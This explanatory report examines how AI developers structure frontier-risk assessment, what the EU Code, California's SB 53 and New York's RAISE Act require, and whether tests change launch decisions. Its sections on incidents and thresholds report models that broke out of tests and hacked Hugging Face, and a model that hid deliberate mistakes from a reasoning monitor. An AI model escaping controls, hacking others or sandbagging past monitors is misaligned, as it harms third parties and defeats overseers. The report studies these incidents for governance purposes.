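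Central teams also make it clearer who is responsible. When The Next Web covered the disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, it argued that regulators, reporters and employees could hold a named team to account. In banking, critics of divided responsibility say that when several people are in charge, "no one really is". Schuett warns that in AI companies, too, two teams may each assume that the other is dealing with a risk.

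Specialists who work alongside the developers can learn about a problem before anyone writes a report on it. The Next Web acknowledged that a central function can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". Overseers in banks, similarly, may not realise that they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them. The embedded specialists, however, may have to deliver bad news to the people whose launch they would delay.

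Stelling and colleagues found no company whose published framework established a central function to coordinate all its work on AI risk, so there is no good example to compare the alternatives with. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group brings some of the work together. In 2025, its leadership rotated in one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation can stop a leader from becoming too comfortable, but the person who accepted a risk may have left the role by the time the consequences appear.

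The three-lines model is a possible compromise. Managers in each part of the business remain responsible for their own risks, while a chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process. Schuett recommends that large technology companies extend an existing risk team to cover AI instead of setting up a separate one, which could make it unclear who is responsible. Smaller AI developers usually have no such team.

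Anthropic's arrangement is close to this compromise, with specialists in several departments and one officer in charge of the policy. Its weakness is that the officer also approves launches. A better version would keep the specialists near the models but have someone with no part in the launch combine their findings. That person would need access to the original test results, because a summary from the developers could leave out an important warning.

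## What did the new laws change?

Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have turned much of the teams' voluntary work into a legal duty. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on their major models and tell a government about serious incidents. This changed less for the leading companies, whose own frameworks, Williams and Freund point out, served as a foundation for the new rules. Developers that had published little have more to do. In California, the law also protects the staff who assess risk.

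The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in final form on July 10, 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Companies don't have to sign the Code, and following it isn't conclusive proof that they comply with the Act.

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, only after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".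 The final version closely follows California's law.

| | EU Code, safety chapter | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Unredacted to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Public | Public |
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office by launch | Public by launch | Public by launch |
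| Internal use | Part of the framework and model report | Summary to the state, usually every three months | Same, on a schedule the state accepts |
| Serious incidents | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Standards for evaluation staff | Yes | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | Non-retaliation is a sign of a healthy risk culture | Legal protection for staff who assess risk | No section on them |
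| Maximum penalty | 3% of yearly sales, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws use computing power to decide which models they cover. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The state laws set the threshold at 10^26 and reserve their main duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between five and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's threshold within a few years. The thresholds could also miss dangerous models, since better algorithms can make a model dangerous without more computing power. California's technology department must advise by January 1, 2027 on whether to change the state's definitions.

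### A framework the company has to follow

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The company chooses its own thresholds. It must review the framework once a year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days.

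The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer violates its own framework. This is probably the law's most important provision, because breaking such a promise used to damage only a company's reputation. But a company that promises more gives the attorney general more to enforce, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

The EU Code requires companies that sign it to be more specific. For the main risks, they have to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and outline the safeguards each tier requires. They must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier their models have reached so far. OpenAI had given this kind of forecasting a smaller role in its 2025 framework.

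Signatories also agree to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This resembles the general commitment Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026. Each signatory still sets its own test for "acceptable" but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

### Staff, time and independence

Only the Code sets standards for the evaluation team itself. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives three examples of suitable qualifications: a doctorate or equivalent experience, having designed a widely used test for the risk in question, or three years of relevant work. The company must give the team enough computing power and engineering help, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

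The company must also give the team enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, whereas OpenAI had reportedly cut its testing to a matter of days by 2025. The 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum, so a company could argue for less time, but it would have to make that case to a regulator.

Signatories must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified after an early search. California only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties, so a developer could comply by describing a very small role for them.

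The Code's rules on responsibility resemble the three lines of defence. A company can be presumed to comply if it does the following:

- gives a board committee or similar body oversight of the risks;
- makes the executives who run research or products responsible for managing them;
- has a different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitor that work and carry out risk assessments;
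- has an internal audit function check whether the whole process is adequate.

If Jared Kaplan is still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, he would be a poor fit for the third role because he is also chief science officer. Anthropic could give the role to someone else or show that another arrangement works. The audit role would probably be new for many companies.

New York's original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, would have similarly required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The final law has no such duty. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires developers to name three contacts for government inquiries, so officials know whom to call but not who accepted a risk.

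### What regulators see that the public doesn't

The Code requires a company's report on a new model to include a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and a list of foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. The company has to explain how it decided to go ahead and whether external evaluators influenced the decision. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months.

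The company can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it. This improves on voluntary disclosure, which let Anthropic redact most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment. But the AI Office needs people who can interpret such evidence. In July 2025 the Code's chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff, hire faster and pay more.

The public gets less information than regulators do. Signatories publish summaries of their reports where this is necessary to reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive details. In California, a large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. An existing system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information. For companies that already published thorough cards, the law may have changed little beyond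 requiring them to continue.

The larger gap in the voluntary system was companies' internal use of their models, because they mostly published assessments at launch. California now requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are normally due every three months, but a developer can propose a different schedule. The public can't request them under the state's records law, so outsiders can't tell how thorough they are. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's public Risk Reports contain broadly the information the state expects.

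### Would companies have to report the July break-ins?

The three sets of rules define a reportable incident differently, and the break-in at Hugging Face shows why this matters. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on July 20, 2026, so it would have had until July 25 if the duty applied.

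California's definition is much narrower. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm on a catastrophic scale also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

No public account of the Hugging Face break-in mentions deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near a catastrophe. The break-in could therefore qualify only as deception, and even that is debatable. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability, not whether the models would evade its controls. But bypassing a network restriction doesn't necessarily deceive the developer.

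New York uses the same definition but a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI reported the break-in to California. The state keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

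### Protection for the people who assess risk

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes frontier-risk assessment teams almost exactly. A developer can't use a contract to stop these employees from telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, and it can't punish them for doing so.

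Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who makes one. Directors and officers must see the reports at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

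This gives assessors a protected way to go over their managers' heads, which most of their job descriptions don't provide. The protection has limits. An assessor who only thinks a test was too short may not have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who discovers a problem by chance may not count as someone responsible for assessing risk, although California's general whistleblower law could still apply. The section also covers only employees, so it probably doesn't protect METR researchers working in Anthropic's offices.

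The Code lists a lack of retaliation, staff surveys and active reporting channels as possible signs of a healthy risk culture. Its chairs thought existing European protections for whistleblowers were too limited and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for them.

### OpenAI's second framework

On May 28, 2026, almost five months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. The document serves as the company's framework under that law and as a public summary of the framework the company needs under the EU Code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

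| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident |
| Manipulation | Dropped | Listed, but "exploratory" |
| Loss of control | Thresholds for self-improvement only; escape and evading safeguards are research topics | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
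| Oversight of changes | Safety Advisory Group and the head of the safety organisation | Legal department; material changes go to a board committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland |

Since 2023, OpenAI has measured catastrophes in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The legal framework's figure is $1 billion, at least 200 times lower. The capability thresholds barely changed, even though a model needs less ability to help cause the smaller amount of damage. The top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold that OpenAI applied to Astra, and the middle weapons tier and the High threshold both concern helping novices make known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI doesn't explain why nearly the same thresholds apply to a much smaller catastrophe.

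The casualty threshold in OpenAI's framework also differs from California's, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40 would exceed the state's threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the framework that it covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them, so the difference may have no legal effect. But staff who relied on the number alone could fail to assess a risk that the law covers.

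Harmful manipulation returned to developers' risk assessments because of the EU Code, which requires every signatory to assess it and set measurable risk tiers for it. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only weapons, certain crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control.

OpenAI's document defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It repeats the company's 2025 case for relying on monitoring after launch. Manipulation has therefore returned to the list without a level at which OpenAI would have to act. The full version that the AI Office receives may contain one. If it doesn't, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code. Google's framework includes a critical level for manipulation, which shows that one can be defined.

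A model reaches the middle tier for loss of control if it performs broadly as well as an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection by several methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could hide most of its deliberate mistakes from a monitor, which is relevant to this tier, but one such test isn't enough to place a model in it. The Preparedness Framework puts the same result under a research topic that has no threshold.

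### A higher floor, more paperwork or more power for lawyers?

California's SB 53 has raised the minimum that companies must publish. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in July 2025. A large developer can no longer legally do that in California with a model the law covers. xAI issued a framework on December 31, 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. The timing suggests that the law prompted it, though xAI had published earlier versions voluntarily.

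There is less evidence that the law has improved the assessments. A company can describe its thresholds in general terms, as xAI now does, and still cover every subject on California's list.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how compliance can fall short of safety. METR based the template mainly on the EU Code and added material from SB 53 in November 2025, including a section on reports about internal use. Developers can copy it freely and fill in the blanks. Parts of it are quite demanding. It suggests new tests each time effective compute doubles and before more teams inside the company get access to a model. In the August version, an example cyber tier starts when a model succeeds half the time on problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. But METR wrote in November that it didn't believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced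 risks to acceptable levels.

Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate document for their legal obligations. Anthropic's is called the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI limits the extra work by using a single model report for both California and the EU, so there may be little duplicated testing.

The split could matter more for enforcement. California can penalise a company for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its own. The promise to halt development of a Critical model until its safeguards are specified appears only in the voluntary Preparedness Framework, so breaking it might not be a violation. California also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and a court could decide that this ban covers promises in the Preparedness Framework.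 Until one does, a company has some incentive to keep its strongest commitments out of the document that regulators enforce.

Lawyers have gained control over the text. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new framework and decides which are needed to keep it "state-of-the-art". Lawyers can judge whether a document satisfies a statute, but whether a testing method is state-of-the-art is a technical question. The Safety Advisory Group and the head of Preparedness can propose changes, but OpenAI appears to have no head of Preparedness now.

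It is much less clear that lawyers have gained control over risk determinations. The legal framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment, and OpenAI followed that procedure for Astra. Staff accounts of how much time the new reports take, or of whether a lawyer has changed a conclusion, would be better evidence than an organisation chart, but no staff member at a leading developer appears to have given one publicly.

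### Who is enforcing the rules?

Europe has the largest penalties. A 3% fine would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales. California's maximum for one violation is less than twice the salary OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance specialists.

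In October 2026, the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the models that had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

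The outcome may depend on whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed how far the exemption reaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports a broad reading of the Act, because it calls for assessment throughout development, including before a model goes on the market. But most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident came from a model that OpenAI never intended to sell. If the exemption covers such models, European law would not cover some of the most dangerous work that assessment teams do.

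The US Federal Trade Commission has started by using an older law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could compare what a company told the public with what its assessors wrote internally. That could discourage companies from exaggerating their safety, but it could also make staff more careful about what they write, which would weaken the internal reports that executives need.

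A New York State Senate bill introduced in May 2026 would require the state to adopt minimum standards for the content of frameworks by July 2028. Under the existing RAISE Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can already write rules and ask for additional reports, and large developers will pay its costs.

Congress could go further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and give them a legal right to be there, which METR's researchers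 at Anthropic don't have. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers would still largely choose their own thresholds.

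## Do the assessments change what companies do?

An assessment is worth doing mainly if a worrying result would change what the company does next. Outsiders cannot be sure that a result changed anything unless they know the launch plan from before the tests, and companies rarely publish that. The public evidence consists mostly of leaks, company statements and the order of events.

### One week for GPT-4o

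GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and that testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the Post's anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

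A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, said the team had planned for the tight schedule. In April, company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. The representative thought a week had been enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team didn't want to repeat it.

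OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and promised more time in future. OpenAI also said that more than 70 external experts had helped assess the model's risks.

These accounts mostly agree on the facts. Nobody quoted in the article said the tests had found anything alarming, and employees had expected the model to pass, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring a bad result. The assessment could have changed which version OpenAI launched, but probably not the date. The fallback was a sensible precaution, but it could help only if a week was long enough for a dangerous ability to show up.

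### From six months to a few days

Experience with GPT-4 suggests that a week of testing might not be enough. Testers discovered some of its concerning abilities only after two months, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by TechBriefly (2025). The newspaper reported in April 2025 that testers had been given six months with GPT-4 but only days with a newer model, o3. One person testing o3 called the faster schedule "reckless" and said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

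According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources also complained that OpenAI had given only older, less capable models the extra training needed to test their full potential for misuse. They said it had tested "checkpoints", intermediate versions of models that it then continued to develop. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

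OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation is a fair answer to part of the criticism, since software can run tests overnight that might take people weeks. But it doesn't help if staff run them on a version of the model that lacks the extra training.

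Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) covered the newspaper's report on April 11. Four days later, OpenAI published the second version of its framework, which no longer promised tests with that training for most models. OpenAI was probably revising the framework long before the report appeared, but if the report was right, OpenAI had stopped keeping that promise before removing it.

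OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that week without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations. If a company decides which of its models count as frontier models, it also determines which assessments the public can expect.

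### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of test results changing a release. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic for the first time ran a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. Staff began using the model on February 24, 2026. Tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

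Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require the restriction. The company stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision "does not stem from" the policy. Under the policy, staff had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. They thought the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if anyone could use the model. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

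The staff's tests therefore changed the release, although the framework's thresholds would have allowed a general launch. This reflects well on Anthropic's judgement but is less reassuring about the written policy, which left the decision to the company's leaders.

The programmer Simon Willison found the security risks credible and thought extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic may also have had other motives, since a restricted launch attracts publicity and serving fewer customers takes less computing power. Public evidence doesn't show whether either influenced the decision.

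Anthropic said in April that it first needed better safeguards, which it planned to test on a less dangerous Opus model. When it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released a model of the same class to the public on June 9, nine weeks after the original announcement, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The public version, Fable 5, blocks high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifted the relevant blocks in Mythos 5, which it offered only to a few trusted partners.

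This sequence matches what Anthropic had said it would do. But nine weeks is short, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change came from better safeguards and how much from a greater willingness to accept risk.

The restriction also did little about risks inside the company. Anthropic reported in its risk update that staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. Withholding the model from the public made misuse by outsiders less likely, but Anthropic still had to rely on internal safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself.

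### Two disputes over OpenAI's cyber rules

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts objected that the company hadn't put in place the misalignment protections that its framework required for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated (Nolan, Fortune, 2026).

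The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's 2025 table of thresholds mentions long-range autonomy in its description of one of the risks. The list of required safeguards beside it includes protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use, but does not make them conditional on long-range autonomy. OpenAI's interpretation fits the purpose of the rule, but it made the requirement narrower than the wording suggests.

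The Hugging Face break-in that July revived the argument. Tyler Johnson, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the models involved clearly could work independently for long periods, and asked where the safeguards were. He and other experts thought the models appeared to meet the definition of Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnson accepted that the definition's wording left room for doubt, because it was unclear whether the models had exploited flaws "of all severity levels".

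OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the break-in with external advisers and would publish a technical report. In September, OpenAI described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave that rating to the models behind the break-in. It had paused some training after the break-in, but it hadn't found that the threshold required a pause.

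### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards after a competitor's careless release, but only under certain conditions. Among other things, OpenAI must judge that the overall risk wouldn't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and share information to show that its safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's.

Another passage in the same document sets none of these conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A competitor's weak safeguards can therefore influence an ordinary launch decision without any public announcement.

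Anthropic's current rules work differently, partly because it has already dropped its general commitment to pause. Its remaining commitments to delay depend on having a clear lead or on competitors being demonstrably careful. Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better than its own and would cost no more to adopt, but it doesn't promise to delay a launch while it catches up.

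Anthropic can also use the risks competitors pose to justify going ahead. If it concludes that the risk across the industry is high and defends its decision partly on the grounds that its own models add little, it must compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of competitors in its Risk Report. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the argument easier to check, but they don't limit how much risk Anthropic can accept.

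### Can one company's restraint help?

Invented numbers can illustrate the case against a developer acting alone. Suppose that five developers offer similar models, and that each model has a 1% chance a year of helping someone cause a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the combined chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9% a year. If one developer withdraws its model, the combined chance falls to about 3.9%. But if its would-be attackers switch to the other four models and raise each one's chance to 1.25%, the combined chance returns to about 4.9%. It could go higher if those four have weaker safeguards. The developer that withdrew would also lose money and the opportunity to do safety research on the most advanced models.

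This argument works best for misuse, because an attacker who can't use one model may be able to use another. It is much weaker for accidents inside a company. If OpenAI had not run the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, the break-in would not have come from a competitor's research cluster instead. A company that pauses dangerous internal work removes that source of risk, although a competitor may later take the same risk with its own models.

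Critics of competitor clauses, including Max Tegmark and Gary Marcus, fear a race to the bottom in which the least careful company sets the standard. Once a dangerous model with almost no safeguards is available, another company can plausibly argue that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is therefore easiest to meet when a competitor has behaved worst. If several companies have such clauses, each reduction in safeguards can also help justify the next.

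OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any reduction under its clause, and in July 2026 Anthropic still thought the situation it feared hadn't arisen. The clauses may matter more when competition is fiercer, but so far the evidence for a race to the bottom comes mainly from changes companies made without invoking the clauses.

Companies may also copy one another's restraint. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI delayed Astra in August, and Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders first in September. All three were dealing with similar improvements in their models' hacking ability, so the order doesn't prove that one company influenced another. These decisions do show that leading developers can hold models back for a while without a law requiring it.

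Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that keeping humans in charge would take more than one company's temporary pause, and he wanted governments to stop the development of superhuman, autonomous systems. That is a reason to seek rules that bind every developer, but a temporary pause can still give defenders time.

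### What outside graders measure

Stelling and colleagues' 2025 scores and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades both depend heavily on what companies publish.

These grades encourage companies to write clearer policies and publish more, but they are poor evidence of whether an assessment affects a launch. A company can earn a good score for a rule it has never had to apply, or lose marks for not describing a process that works well.

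Watchdogs such as the Midas Project come closer to grading compliance when they check a launch against a specific promise the developer made. They usually have to work from public documents, so they can end up arguing about what a vague rule means, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Do thresholds bind, or do companies rewrite them?

| Case | What staff found | What the company did | Evidence that the finding caused it |
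|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | No alarming result reported | Launched after one week of tests | None, although leaders had agreed a fallback |
| o3, 2025 | Testers complained of too little time | Defended its faster testing | None that a result changed the launch |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Could not rule out a weapons threshold | Launched with stricter protections | Strong, because the policy required them |
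| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A large jump in hacking ability | Limited access to selected partners | Strong, but the policy didn't require it |
| Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, 2026 | The model arguably met the literal wording | Changed the wording | Strong, because Anthropic explained its reasons |
| Astra, 2026 | First possibly, then actually Critical | Paused some work and delayed the launch | Strong for the pause on work that fell short of security rules |

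The Opus 4 and Astra cases support the view that thresholds constrain companies. In both, staff reached an inconvenient conclusion and the company applied stronger protections. The slowdown at OpenAI was substantial. In mid-August, its safety lead, Mia Glaese, said the company was "very far" from running normally again, The Next Web reported.

The change to Anthropic's weapons threshold fits the opposite view. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic acknowledged that on a "very literal reading" the model, like many others, already gave "significant help" to groups trying to develop new biological or chemical weapons. It argued that this help was only a general gain in productivity, not the danger the threshold was meant to cover, and said it would probably revise the policy, which it did the following month.

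Anthropic had a reasonable case for changing the threshold. It announced its intention beforehand, and the stricter test it was already using resembled language in an earlier version of the policy. But these facts don't show whether Anthropic was correcting a badly written threshold or avoiding the consequences of crossing it.

An earlier example came in October 2024, when Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to replicate itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests. Anthropic said it no longer thought the ability level it had first chosen called for those safeguards. Bogen's worry about OpenAI, that companies may give a risk lower priority just as their models approach it, applies here too.

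But rewriting a threshold doesn't always keep a company from meeting it. Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026, then announced in November that it had met the new version.

The cases suggest that thresholds have the most effect when the company can meet their requirements within weeks or months. Anthropic had prepared its stricter protections before it launched Opus 4, and OpenAI could restart work on Astra as it moved jobs to more secure systems. No leading developer is yet publicly known to have cancelled a valuable model, or held one back indefinitely, because its framework required it.

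The public cases are also a biased sample. If a team persuades executives to wait a week, fix a safeguard or launch an older version, the company has little reason to announce it. If OpenAI had used its fallback for GPT-4o, customers might have received the earlier version under the same name. Staff whose warnings were ignored have more reason to talk to reporters than staff whose warnings worked, but confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation can keep them quiet. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of known cases how often an assessment changes a launch.
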